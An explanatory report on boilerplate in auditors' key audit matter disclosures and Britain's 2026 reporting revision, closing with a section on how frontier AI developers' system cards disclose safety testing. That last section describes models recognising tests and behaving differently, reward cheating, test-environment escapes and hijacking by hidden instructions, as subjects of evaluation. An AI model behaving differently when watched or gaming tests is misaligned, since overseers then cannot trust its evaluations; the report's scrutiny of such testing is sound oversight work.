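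The FRC's *Snapshot 1 Understandability and useability of auditor reports* applies the stock-phrase measure to 396 British reports issued in 2021. A team of academics calculated the share of each report made up of four-word phrases that were common across the whole group. Banks averaged 0.45, and financial services companies, many of which are investment funds with short reports, averaged 0.65. Even very long reports scored at least 0.3, because auditing standards prescribe some of the wording.

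Shorter reports scored higher for boilerplate, which may partly be because prescribed passages make up a larger share of a short report. If those passages take up 2,000 words, they fill half of a 4,000-word report but a fifth of a 10,000-word one. The reports with more boilerplate were also easier to read, according to a formula that estimates how many years of education a text requires. A regulator who asked only for simpler reports might therefore get more standard wording.

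### When repetition is accurate

Last year's description of a key audit matter (KAM) may still be the most accurate one if the same figure is the hardest in the accounts every year and the auditor tests it in the same way. For a forestry scheme, that figure is always the value of its trees, so an auditor could report a new KAM each year only by inventing one. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a property company that values its buildings or a bank that estimates its loan losses.

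Carlé, Pappert and Quick (2023), in *Text similarity, boilerplates and their determinants in key audit matters disclosure*, point out that rewording an entry without adding information could mislead readers, who might take the new words for a new development. Standard wording also makes companies easier to compare. But a reader who finds the same paragraph two years in a row cannot tell whether the auditor looked again and found nothing new or just copied the text.

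### How much the reports repeat

The most detailed count comes from New Zealand, where Lina Li of the University of Auckland examined 470 audit reports on 235 organisations for 2020 and 2021. The country's accounting standard setter published her results in 2022 as *Key audit matters* (unrelated to the systematic review of the same name). On average, 84 per cent of an organisation's KAMs in 2021 repeated a topic from 2020. Forestry and property schemes had no new topics.

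Li compared the wording for the 155 organisations whose topics had all stayed the same, using software that looks for matching runs of at least four words. The median similarity was 66 per cent, and listed companies repeated less than most other organisations. Li used a different method to compare KAMs on the same topic across organisations. The average similarity was about 50 per cent, rising to about 60 per cent when the organisations shared an industry or an audit firm.

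The New Zealand report describes this as a good balance between comparability and detail, but nobody has established what the right score would be. The pandemic also made these years unusual. Sixty per cent of the 2020 reports discussed Covid-19 in a KAM, compared with 39 per cent of the 2021 reports, so auditors must have removed or rewritten some passages as the pandemic's effects changed. They might have repeated more text in more typical years.

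Japanese auditors' KAMs carry digital tags that let a computer extract each part of an entry. XBRL International's *Insights from Japan's Digitally Tagged KAMs* used these tags to compare about 2,800 descriptions of how auditors addressed a KAM. About 500 of them, or 18 per cent, were more than 90 per cent similar to at least one other. In roughly 80 per cent of these cases, the same audit firm had written both. The comparison used machine translations, which may have made some texts look more alike than they were in Japanese. Even so, the concentration within firms suggests that auditors used shared templates as well as describing similar problems.

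Two years of reports are too few to show a trend. Britain has the longest record under the newer rules, and *Back to where it started* (2024) found that British reports became more like the previous year's, more like those of their peers, and fuller of boilerplate. The study infers that audit firms gradually built up standard blocks of text. It also found that precisely worded KAMs were associated with a positive market reaction, as some earlier research had reported, but that this association weakened as the wording became more similar.

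Reports in the rest of Europe have changed less consistently. Küster (2024), in *The determinants of linguistic features in key audit matters*, found that key audit matters had become longer, more specific and more quantitative since 2016, but also contained more boilerplate phrases. An auditor can make a report both more specific and more boilerplate by adding the size of a goodwill balance and a standard paragraph about testing valuation models.

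Yeap, Elms and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretations and Compliance of Key Audit Matter Disclosures in European Firms*, scored how well the KAMs in 13,797 annual observations from 28 countries followed ISA 701 guidance. Scores rose modestly from 2016 to 2022 but were persistently lower in Britain and the Netherlands, which had adopted KAMs early. Yeap and colleagues suggest that auditors there may have come to treat compliance as a routine. That would be discouraging, because it would mean that experience makes the reports worse. Alternatively, British auditors may have formed their habits under the 2013 rule, so their reports matched the later international checklist less closely.

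Several studies reached more favourable conclusions. Seebeck and Kaya (2023), in *The Power of Words*, found that British and Irish reports became more specific after the reform, and *Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful* (2023) concluded that British disclosures were specific to the company. Deneuve and colleagues, cited by Carlé and colleagues, found that British KAMs differed considerably from those on the same subject at other companies in the industry. Küster, Steindl and Göttsche (2025), in *The informational content of key audit matters*, used a language model trained on financial text and found that the content of KAMs was informative about later bad accounting outcomes.

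Most of this evidence is compatible with a rise in boilerplate, because the studies used different comparisons. A report from 2020 can be far more specific than one from 2012, when almost every report was the same, and still be less specific than one from 2014. An entry that repeats last year's words can also help predict trouble if the company still has the same weakness. The disagreement over how closely British entries resemble those of peer companies is harder to reconcile, and may result from how each team measured similarity.

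Some people in the profession have also noticed the reports becoming more routine. Jayne Kerr, a policy leader at the accounting firm PwC, said in ICAEW's *How the audit report is evolving* that the extended report had become "somewhat business as usual".

### Fewer critical audit matters

American reports also list fewer critical audit matters (CAMs) than they did at first. At the largest listed companies, the average fell 15 per cent, from 1.69 per report to 1.43 by the third year. At smaller companies, the PCAOB counted an average of 1.23 in the first year and 1.12 in the first few months of the second.

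These averages cover only reports with at least one CAM. An average of 1.12 therefore means that at least 88 per cent of the smaller companies' reports contained exactly one, since at most 12 in every 100 could have had more. Most of these reports no longer differed in the number of CAMs and could differ only in the subject and the description.

A short list of matters can reflect good judgement. Readers pay less attention to the rest of the accounts when the audit report contains several KAMs, and some of the first CAMs concerned acquisitions or pandemic losses that did not recur. But when the PCAOB published the figures, it reminded auditors to report every matter that meets the definition, and added that inflation, the pandemic and geopolitical instability might produce more CAMs. The numbers had therefore fallen when one might have expected them to rise.

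### What happens when the auditor changes

A change of auditor helps show whether a report's wording comes from the company's circumstances or the auditor's habits, because the company's warehouses and tax disputes stay much the same when a new audit firm arrives. If the text then changes sharply, the old wording was not the only accurate way to describe those circumstances.

Carlé and colleagues tested this on 297 reports on 99 large German companies from 2017 to 2019. They compared KAMs on the same issue at the same company in consecutive years. Their similarity score is based on the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and a score of 1 means the texts are identical. The average was about 0.8 when the auditor stayed the same and 0.27 after a change of audit firm. Companies with proportionally more equity and less debt also had more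 repetitive KAMs. This fits the innocent explanation that stable companies give auditors less to update, but the result is much less striking than the effect of changing the firm.

A new audit firm brings its own template, so a company that changes auditors may only exchange one set of standard paragraphs for another. The drop to 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that the new auditor told readers more. It is better evidence of where the repetition came from than of how to fix it.

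Replacing the audit partner while keeping the same firm seems to matter less than changing firms. In Federsel's European data, as summarised in *Accounting Across Borders* (Federsel, 2026), a change of firm significantly affected how new the KAMs were, while a change of partner had only limited effects. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) explains why a new partner might be expected to make a difference. A new partner has no ties to the previous audit, does not know the managers, and has to plan the work independently, so may notice something the old one had stopped seeing.

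Yet Rousseau and Zehms, in *Audit Partner Style in Key Audit Matter Reporting Decisions*, found that British partners differed consistently from one another in how much they reported and how varied their topics were, even across different clients and industries. One partner may regularly report four KAMs where another would report two. This is compatible with Federsel's result if a new partner starts from last year's text and the firm's template, works with the same national office, and so makes only modest changes.

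### Five informal rules

The 30 interviews by Griffith and colleagues show most clearly why firms limit it. Auditors described informal rules of thumb alongside the official process of spreadsheets and reviews, and the researchers sorted these rules into five groups.

| Rule | Auditors who raised it | Likely effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be an outlier | 97% | The number, topics and wording of CAMs stay close to those of similar companies |
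| Never report zero CAMs | 76% | Even a straightforward audit gets one |
| Keep at least one recurring CAM | 28% | The same topic returns every year |
| No surprises for the client | 100% | Management sees the text early and has time to respond |
| No surprises for readers | 90% | The entry adds little to what the company has disclosed |

Almost all the auditors wanted to avoid standing out. Firms circulated data on how many CAMs their own teams and their competitors were reporting. One partner used the PCAOB's criteria to narrow six candidates to two, and was also reassured to learn that audits were averaging 1.85 CAMs. Companies made the same comparisons with their competitors. A national office partner admitted that teams sometimes wrote a CAM to resemble a peer's "when it's not directly on point".

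Auditors feared inspection most. PCAOB inspectors select some of each firm's audits and examine the files, and an unusual report might draw their attention. An auditor who reports no CAMs may have to defend that decision, while one who reports an ordinary CAM on goodwill probably will not. One partner recalled reviewing an audit for which everyone involved was comfortable reporting no CAMs, but the team reported one anyway "to just stay out of the crosshairs of the PCAOB".

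The PCAOB encouraged auditors to report at least one CAM without quite requiring it. In March 2019, shortly before the first reports, it issued guidance repeating that it expected at least one in most audits. Some partners said firms at first accepted that a company might have none, but later pushed back against teams that were likely to report none. In practice, nearly every audit had at least one, and Burke and colleagues counted only ten companies without any in the first year.

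The rule about recurring CAMs follows from the rule against reporting zero CAMs. If an auditor's only CAM is the client's purchase of a competitor, and the purchase is complete by the following year, the auditor must then either report no CAMs or explain why an old, unchanged estimate has become critical. It is safer to include the estimate from the start. Only 28 per cent of the auditors mentioned this rule, but they came from three of the four largest firms and described it as something their firms expected. One partner who had not planned ahead in this way did not know what to report after the client wrote off much of its goodwill, the subject of the previous CAM.

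A needless CAM can also be hard to remove. Another partner described a client that had no obvious CAM in the first year but was given one because the firm wanted it. When a real one arose the next year, the report would contain two, "because they can't drop the first one".

The two rules about surprises protect auditors from client complaints as well as from inspectors. The standard discourages auditors from disclosing original information, and most auditors treated this as a ban, so managers had little to fear. One auditor said audit committees relaxed once they saw how little detail the drafts contained.

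In 2019, PCAOB staff criticised some firms' guidance for putting the same boilerplate about internal controls into every CAM. But their inspections concentrated on whether auditors had documented every candidate CAM and performed the procedures they described. Inspectors can check both against the audit file, whereas faulting an auditor for an accurate but unnecessary paragraph is much harder. Griffith and colleagues doubt that inspections alone will improve CAMs, because audit teams were already working hard on the points the inspectors raised.

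About half of the auditors (52 per cent) doubted that CAMs made the report more useful, and a third thought that expecting one in every audit had made them less meaningful. More than a third, including some of the partners who led the work at their firms, struggled to say what a high-quality CAM would contain. Auditors who are unsure what a good CAM looks like have another reason to copy one that has already been accepted.

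The interviews, mostly at the largest firms, covered only the first year of CAMs, when everyone was unsure what the PCAOB would accept. The percentages count people who brought up a subject, so they may understate how many followed a rule. Even so, the later fall in CAMs is what one would expect from these rules, which discourage auditors from reporting none but give them little reason to report a second or third. The evidence from Japan of copying within firms also suggests that the problem extends beyond the United States.

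### Would a jury blame the auditor?

American auditors also have to consider lawsuits. If a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, the shareholders' lawyers can quote the CAM in court, so auditors may feel safer reusing wording from hundreds of other reports than writing a candid new sentence. A CAM can help the auditor if jurors think it gave investors fair warning, but it can hurt if they think the auditor knew exactly where the problem was and still missed it.

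Experiments support both possibilities. Brasel and colleagues (2016) gave mock jurors a case in which an auditor had failed to detect a misstatement. Jurors tended to blame the auditor less if the report had included a critical audit matter (CAM) about that area, because investors could then have seen the danger for themselves. This happened only when the misstatement would otherwise have been hard to foresee.

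Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, found a similar effect among MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys. Participants read mock audit reports with and without CAMs and answered questions about how comfortable they were with the reports (University of Texas at Austin, *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors*, 2016). A CAM lowered their confidence in the part of the accounts it covered before anyone knew of an error. When an error later came to light, they held the auditor less responsible.

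Gimbar and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in a case that depended on a precise accounting rule, where a CAM made jurors more likely to hold the auditor liable.

The type of error may explain the difference. Kachelmeier and colleagues limit their conclusion to figures with high measurement uncertainty, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. A warning that such a figure is uncertain makes a later error easier to forgive, because reasonable people could have disagreed about the figure. A precise rule leaves less room for disagreement, so if the company broke the rule on an item the auditor had flagged, the warning looks more like proof that the auditor should have caught the error. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different cases and participants.

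Removing a CAM is also risky for the auditor. Vinson and colleagues (2019) gave 336 people eligible for jury service a case in which an auditor had reported a CAM in earlier years. They were more likely to find the auditor negligent if the auditor had dropped the CAM in the year of the misstatement than if the auditor had kept it. An auditor who knows this has a reason to repeat a CAM after the difficulty has passed, since an unnecessary paragraph has almost no downside and leaving it out could look careless.

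Jurors may also hold detail against auditors. In another experiment, naming a CAM did not significantly change the verdict, but describing the specific audit procedures made jurors more likely to find negligence. The effect shrank when the report explained that an audit offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but no guarantee. International standards require that explanation, but the PCAOB left it out of its own. American auditors may therefore have a stronger legal reason than auditors elsewhere to describe their work vaguely.

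It is doubtful, however, that fear of juries influenced the text much. The auditors Griffith and colleagues interviewed reported little or no worry that CAMs would lead to lawsuits, and most had not consulted a lawyer about them. Lawyers may still have shaped the firms' templates before the audit teams received them. But repetitive entries are also common in Germany and Japan, where no jury would hear a shareholder's claim against an auditor, so fear of juries cannot be the main cause everywhere.

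## What makes an auditor's disclosure useful, and how have the rules changed?

Investors tend to praise audit disclosures that are specific to the company, contain figures and state what the auditor found. American rules let auditors omit their findings, and most do. Britain revised its rules in May 2026 to get more findings into auditors' reports. The revision applies only to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so nobody has yet tested whether it works.

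### The entries investors chose

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, a panel that gives the regulator investors' views, has voted each year since 2024 on the most "decision-useful" CAMs and KAMs. Anyone can nominate an entry by explaining in up to 500 words how it helps investors (PCAOB Investor Advisory Group, *Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023*, 2024). The members then vote for three. The call for nominations sets no other criterion, so the reasons people give are the best guide to what the group values.

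Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*, describes the group's second report, which came out in January 2026. The group received 20 nominations from the audits of 11 companies and chose three entries on 2024 accounts:

- Deloitte's CAM on Boeing's fixed-price development contracts, under which Boeing agrees a price before it knows what the work will cost;
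- PwC's KAM on long-term contracts at Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines;
- KPMG's KAM on the money that Compass, a catering company, had set aside for taxes it might owe.

In *PCAOB Investor Panel Selects Best Critical, Key Audit Matters of 2024*, Ho (2025) reports that an anonymous analyst liked the Boeing entry because Deloitte was specific about both the problem and its own work on it. Elizabeth Mooney, a former partner in the research arm of an investment company, nominated the Rolls-Royce entry. Mooney wanted to know which of management's judgements PwC had challenged, because an analyst can then vary those assumptions when forecasting profit and cash flow. Jared Goodman, who manages shares for Colorado's public employee pension fund, praised KPMG for using numbers, setting out its steps and showing how hard the Compass audit had been.

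Some investors mainly want an auditor to confirm what they already think. Jack Ciesielski, a portfolio manager, nominated all three of the previous year's winners. Two came from the audit of Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate with large insurance businesses. Ciesielski already considered an insurer's reserve for unpaid claims one of the most "rubbery numbers" in its accounts, and was glad to see that the auditor agreed.

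Even the winning entries left out information their nominators wanted. Mooney pointed to PwC's closing sentence, in which it agreed that management's estimates were "materially appropriate". Readers could already have assumed this because PwC had given the accounts a clean opinion. Mooney would have preferred to know whether the estimates were at the low or high end of the range PwC considered acceptable. Goodman asked how confident KPMG was and what had worried it.

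Goodman also told the group that Britain led the world in auditors' reports. Goodman thought British KAMs often include conclusions, figures and the auditor's own perspective, while American CAMs seem to be "serving the needs of management". The votes favoured Britain less clearly, since one of the three winners for 2024 was American and so were all three for 2023, although 15 of the 26 entries nominated that year were KAMs. Goodman suggested that British audits were probably better too, but a well-written entry is weak evidence of a good audit.

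Very few people took part, with only seven individuals or organisations submitting nominations in the first year. The exercise therefore provides good examples and shows what keen readers want, but it cannot establish how most investors use the entries or whether the winners helped anyone invest better.

### What the group wants changed

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group mainly wants the PCAOB to require auditors to state their conclusions, which is now optional, according to *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (Lynn, 2026). The group also wants auditors to report more CAMs and choose less routine topics. Its smaller suggestions include more figures, fuller descriptions of procedures, more bullet points, and wider coverage of CAMs on the research platforms that investors use.

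Members had already proposed in 2023 that the definition of a CAM be changed. They thought the phrase "especially challenging" led auditors to report only about 1.5 CAMs on average, fewer than the PCAOB had intended. Martin Bauman, a former chief auditor of the PCAOB, suggested replacing "especially" with "more".

There is a stronger case for reporting what auditors found than for listing more matters. The asset managers whom Maroun and colleagues interviewed cared little about the number of key audit matters, and a longer list can distract readers from the rest of the accounts. An extra critical audit matter on an unusual tax dispute might justify that distraction, but another standard paragraph on goodwill would not.

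The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents the American audit profession, advised the PCAOB against a new project to reopen the CAM standard, citing evidence that CAMs already meet their objectives. Whether they do depends on the objective, since some investors in the PCAOB's 2022 survey still wanted to know the outcome of the audit procedures.

### A graded finding at Rolls-Royce

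KPMG, Rolls-Royce's auditor, had once provided the kind of information Mooney asked for. In its report on the company's 2013 accounts, in the first season of Britain's expanded reports, KPMG added a paragraph headed "Our findings" to each risk, which the rule did not require. In several of these paragraphs, it graded management's estimates as balanced, cautious or optimistic.

CFA Institute's *The “Rolls Royce” of Auditors’ Reports* (2014) called KPMG's audit report on Rolls-Royce the star of a two-day PCAOB meeting on auditor reporting. According to KPMG's *Sharing audit insights* (2014), Rolls-Royce was one of three companies where KPMG tried this kind of report, and another company's audit committee chairman then asked for "a 'Rolls-Royce' audit report".

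The entry on Rolls-Royce's civil aerospace profit shows what a finding can add to a disclosure. Rolls-Royce sells engines to airlines, along with long-term contracts to maintain them. Like Carillion, it recorded profit on unfinished contracts based on forecasts of their total cost.

Small changes in such a forecast can have a large effect on reported profit. Suppose a maintenance contract will bring in £100 million and the company has spent £40 million on it so far. If the company expects a total cost of £80 million, the contract is half complete, so it records £50 million of revenue and £10 million of profit. If it expects £90 million, one-eighth more, the contract is only 44 per cent complete and the profit so far falls by more than half, to £4.4 million.

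The table compares phrases from KPMG's entry, which Kishnadwala (2015), in *From published accounts*, reprinted, with the wording a generic entry might have used.

| KPMG's words | What a reader learns | Generic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "significant life-cycle cost improvement" | The profit recorded today assumes that maintenance will become cheaper later | "Contract estimates involve judgement" |
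| "each significant airframe that is powered by the Group's engines" | KPMG examined the forecasts by type of aircraft, so a bad programme was less likely to be hidden in an average | "We tested key assumptions" |
| "weaknesses in the design and operation of controls" | The company's own checks on these estimates were partly unreliable | "We tested relevant controls" |
| "increased the scope and depth of our detailed testing" | KPMG did more work than it had planned because of those weaknesses | No equivalent |
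| "no significant errors in calculation" | Any remaining doubt concerns the assumptions, since the arithmetic was sound | "We checked the calculations" |
| "mildly cautious profit recognition" | KPMG thought the reported profit was, if anything, a little low | "We found the estimates acceptable" |

The last phrase is the most useful to an analyst because it gives a direction. Someone who suspected Rolls-Royce of flattering its profits would learn that an auditor with access to the contracts disagreed. But KPMG did not put a figure on "mildly", so the difference might have been £5 million or £50 million.

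A grade also means more if the auditor is willing to give unflattering ones. Daimler, the German carmaker, had the right to sell Rolls-Royce its half of an engine business that the two companies owned together. KPMG called Rolls-Royce's estimate of what it might have to pay "acceptable but mildly optimistic", which meant the recorded liability was somewhat low. It graded several other estimates as balanced. KPMG stated that these findings were not opinions on the individual risks, so it could call an estimate mildly optimistic and still give a clean opinion on the accounts as a whole.

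Such grades did not become universal, even at KPMG. Its entry on Carillion's contracts three years later did not say whether the estimates were cautious or optimistic. One reason may be that grading depends on management's cooperation, which CFA Institute noted KPMG had when it added the findings at Rolls-Royce. A finance director has more reason to object to published grades when several estimates are optimistic than when most are balanced. If auditors grade only where management is willing, investors will probably get the fewest grades at the companies where they would be most useful, which is an argument for making grades mandatory.

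### What Britain cut from the report

From October 2025 to January 2026, the FRC consulted on a revision after complaints about the length and usability of auditors' reports. Its *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) summarises the responses and explains the final decisions.

The FRC also shortened auditors' reports. Auditors can now link to a general statement of their responsibilities on the FRC's website instead of printing it in every report. The FRC returned to "reporting by exception" for matters that auditors must report by law, such as a company's failure to keep adequate accounting records. An auditor mentions such a matter only if something is wrong. All 24 respondents who commented on this change supported it.

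Another passage, on how far the audit could detect fraud and other irregularities, had become notorious for boilerplate. The FRC removed it from most auditors' reports but kept it for companies whose auditors must report key audit matters (KAMs). Many respondents wanted it removed from those reports too, but several investors found it useful.

These cuts will shorten reports without making the remaining text more informative. They will also complicate later research, because if an auditor moves 1,000 standard words to a website, the share of stock phrases in the report will fall even if every KAM stays the same.

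### What Britain added

The revised 2026 standard requires auditors to give key observations on each KAM where these are relevant to readers. European reforms adopted in 2014 already required key observations, where relevant, in the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, as the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group points out. Britain kept that requirement after leaving the European Union. The revised standard extends it to every audit that must include KAMs. For listed companies, the new guidance on what to write is probably the bigger change.

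The guidance comes close to endorsing what KPMG did in 2013. Auditors often test an estimate by calculating their own figure or an acceptable range, and they may now tell readers how management's estimate compares. Suppose an insurer expects to pay £92 million in outstanding claims, and its auditor considers anything from £90 million to £110 million reasonable. The auditor could write that the estimate is near the lower end of that range. A reader would then know that the insurer could have recorded up to £18 million less profit before tax and still received a clean opinion.

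But auditors must word this carefully, because the FRC tells them to avoid implying that management is biased, that the accounts contain a material misstatement, or that management takes the same approach to its other estimates. The caution is fair, since every figure in the range is acceptable and one low estimate does not establish a pattern, but it also gives a risk-averse audit firm a reason to delete the sentence.

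Auditors may have no key observation to report on some key audit matters. If the only question is whether management chose a permissible accounting treatment, the auditor may have nothing to add beyond confirming that it did. Auditors do not have to perform extra tests just to have something to report.

Auditors may also choose to explain why a matter took much more work than they had planned. The FRC's examples include a material misstatement, weak controls, and a change in management's accounting after the auditor challenged it. This explanation could reveal more than a grade, because a reader might learn that management first proposed a different figure from the one published.

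Two further requirements concern internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Both apply to companies that report against the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for boards. The first requires the auditor to describe how the company's controls affected the audit. For example, if a company reliably matches every invoice to a delivery, the auditor can test that control and examine fewer invoices. If the auditor had planned to rely on a control but could not, the report may mention this where it matters to readers.

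The auditor must then decide whether any "significant deficiency" in controls belongs in the public report. Auditors already report such deficiencies privately to the audit committee. To decide which to publish, they consider whether the deficiency had a significant and pervasive effect on how they assessed risk or responded to it, and whether it is relevant to readers. A problem the company fixed before year-end usually would not qualify. Fraud by managers might qualify, as might management's failure to fix a deficiency the auditor had already reported. The auditor should leave out details that someone could exploit, such as how to get around a payment control that is still broken.

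The FRC does not expect many such disclosures. Even a few could be valuable, because the investors Maroun and colleagues interviewed thought an unexpected KAM about controls might change their decisions. Auditors could already report deficiencies as KAMs, but the FRC found in its reviews that they almost never did.

### What respondents disagreed about

The consultation drew 27 responses, 14 of them from audit firms and 5 from investors or their representatives. The table shows how respondents split on the main proposals. Some did not comment on every proposal.

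| Proposal | For | Against | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key observations on every KAM | 17 | 3 | Only where relevant to users |
| Effect of the company's controls on the audit | 17 | 9 | Kept, without guidance that auditors explain why they did not seek to rely on controls |
| Reporting of the gravest control deficiencies | 10, fully or partly | 16 | Kept, with the two considerations above in place of the term "highly material" |
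| Return to reporting by exception | 24 | 0 | Adopted |

The responses are not a representative sample of the people affected. Audit firms outnumbered investors by almost three to one, and the firms would have to do the extra writing and deal with any complaints. Some of the 16 responses against reporting control deficiencies must have come from outside the firms, because there were only 14 firms, but the totals do not show how investors split.

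Respondents warned that compulsory key observations would add clutter. Under the original draft, an auditor with nothing to observe would have had to say so, and a serious finding might have been lost among several empty ones. The FRC responded by dropping the requirement for observations that would not be relevant to users. This should prevent some pointless sentences, but it also gives auditors an acceptable reason to leave observations out. American auditors told Griffith and colleagues that they tried not to stand out, and British auditors with similar habits may disclose few observations by judging the rest irrelevant.

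The FRC made a similar concession on the auditor's views about the company's accounting practices, which auditors already share with the audit committee. The draft would have required auditors to include significant views in their key observations, but the final guidance only suggests using them as a basis for those observations.

Cost was another common objection. Audit firms, professional bodies and some companies predicted more work for senior staff and more arguments with management. The FRC replied that auditors already do the underlying work and report the results to the audit committee, so any extra discussion should be limited to cases where the two sides seriously disagree. It added that disclosure helps readers most in those cases. Investor groups generally accepted the higher cost if the information was useful.

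The American evidence of modest costs gives the FRC some support. But American auditors mostly describe procedures, which managers have little reason to dispute. Auditors and managers will probably take much longer to agree on a sentence that places an estimate at the optimistic end of a range. The FRC conceded that it could not quantify the benefits, so its conclusion that they outweigh the costs is a judgement.

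Reporting control deficiencies could falsely reassure readers, who may assume that the controls are sound if an auditor reports no deficiency. The FRC replied that nobody could reasonably read the new passage as assurance, especially beside a description of how controls affected the audit. It also added a clarification to the statement on its website, but readers who need it may never go there.

The return to reporting by exception makes this harder to explain, because readers will have to interpret silence differently in different parts of the same report. When an auditor doesn't mention accounting records, readers may infer that the auditor considered them and found no reason to report a failure. They can infer much less when no control deficiency is mentioned, because the auditor may not have tested the control or may have found a deficiency that fell below the threshold for publication.

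The board's own statement could confuse readers further. Under a recent change to the Corporate Governance Code, boards must declare whether their material controls were effective on the last day of the financial year. The auditor's work covers the whole year but a narrower set of controls. If a serious weakness lasted until November, the board could truthfully declare its controls effective at the end of December, while the auditor could still describe the weakness if it thought it relevant to readers.

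Some respondents also feared that managers would be less candid in private if the auditor might publish more of what they said. The FRC answered that KAMs already come from private communications with the audit committee, and that auditors would use their judgement about what to publish. The American interviews showed little sign that managers became less candid after CAMs began. This is mildly reassuring, but those CAMs seldom included findings, so managers had little reason to become guarded.

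### An untested revision

These changes are not yet in force, so nobody has studied their effects. The closest evidence is the experiment by Elliott, Fanning and Peecher on auditors' commentary, but students valuing companies are in a very different situation from a listed company negotiating the wording of a sentence with its auditor.

The FRC has promised a trial scheme in which firms can work through problems with the new requirements, an updated set of example reports, and a review once the standard is in use. The example reports may matter a great deal. Many respondents asked for them, and some audit firms warned that without strong guidance the new rules would produce more boilerplate. But the examples could also lead to boilerplate, because an official example is the safest text for an audit firm to copy.

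## What do frontier AI system cards disclose, and who checks them?

The leading AI developers publish a lot about the tests they run on their models, but explain less clearly how the results led them to release a model. External reviewers test some of the models, and researchers and commentators study the published cards, but no one has to give an independent opinion on a card as a whole. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the published terms don't require those auditors to make their findings public.

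### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and its September card for version 5.1 has more than 200, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations must apply to use it.

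Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new system card section by section. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and has reviewed many such cards. The first six sections cover the following subjects.

| Section of the 5.2 card | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 1. Training | How Anthropic trained the model |
| 2. Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological threats, autonomy, an outside report on capabilities, and an update on alignment risk |
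| 3. Cybersecurity | The model's hacking abilities |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | How the model handles harmful requests |
| 5. Agentic safety | Influence campaigns, and hidden instructions that could hijack a model working on its own |
| 6. Alignment | Cheating during training, behaviour in pilot use, escapes from test environments, honesty, and outside testing |

Alignment here means whether the model does what its developers intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The second section therefore comes closest to explaining the release decision. It contains several key judgements, which are safety conclusions that were hard to reach and that the release depends on.

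To test whether the model could help people enough with biology to cross Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, Anthropic gave teams difficult research tasks to complete with the model's help. In a task on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was.

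Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. This is a serious gap, because a reader can see that one estimate rose by almost 80 per cent between two models but can't tell whether the next such rise would matter. Mowshowitz described these assessments as "a function of vibes", but added that most of the resulting decisions were good.

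Investors made a similar complaint about audit reports that list procedures without findings. Anthropic did report its findings and conclusions, but it left out the rule, if it had one, for getting from the findings to the conclusions. It may not have had a precise rule, since experts often have to weigh several imperfect tests together, but it could have told readers that.

In the card, Anthropic also judged that the model did not cross a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. A few days before the release, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's judgement, finding it hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes press coverage that also linked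 the release to METR's report. Readers could debate Anthropic's judgement because METR had published its own estimate.

### Uncertainty about the tests themselves

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in the 5.2 card by examining activity inside the model during automated tests of its behaviour. An AI judge then scored each test from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice.

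*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model reached that score in 43 per cent of tests, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness affected its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema found little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it had changed the model's behaviour.

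A reader who knows only how often a model recognises tests can't tell whether the results understate or exaggerate the danger. Suppose a model recognises 43 per cent of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. It will misbehave in only 0.57 per cent of the tests overall, so the developer will underestimate the problem by almost half. But a model might also misbehave more when it thinks a situation is obviously made up, in which case the tests would exaggerate the danger.

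Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a number that makes its own evidence look weaker. The card's unusual detail on this point made the criticism possible. Comparing developers by how many problems they disclose can mislead, since a developer that measures less will have fewer problems to report.

### The Risk Reports behind the cards

Anthropic publishes its full argument about risk in Risk Reports, which are separate from its system cards. Each report covers several models, including some Anthropic has not released, and explains why it considers the overall risk acceptable. The cards rely on that analysis and add what is new about a particular model. The 5.2 card, for example, presents alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment.

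Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends about 60 pages on the danger that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. It divides the argument into eight claims. One is that models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. Others concern misalignment Anthropic might have missed, the safeguards that might contain it, and whether the company has thought of all the important dangers.

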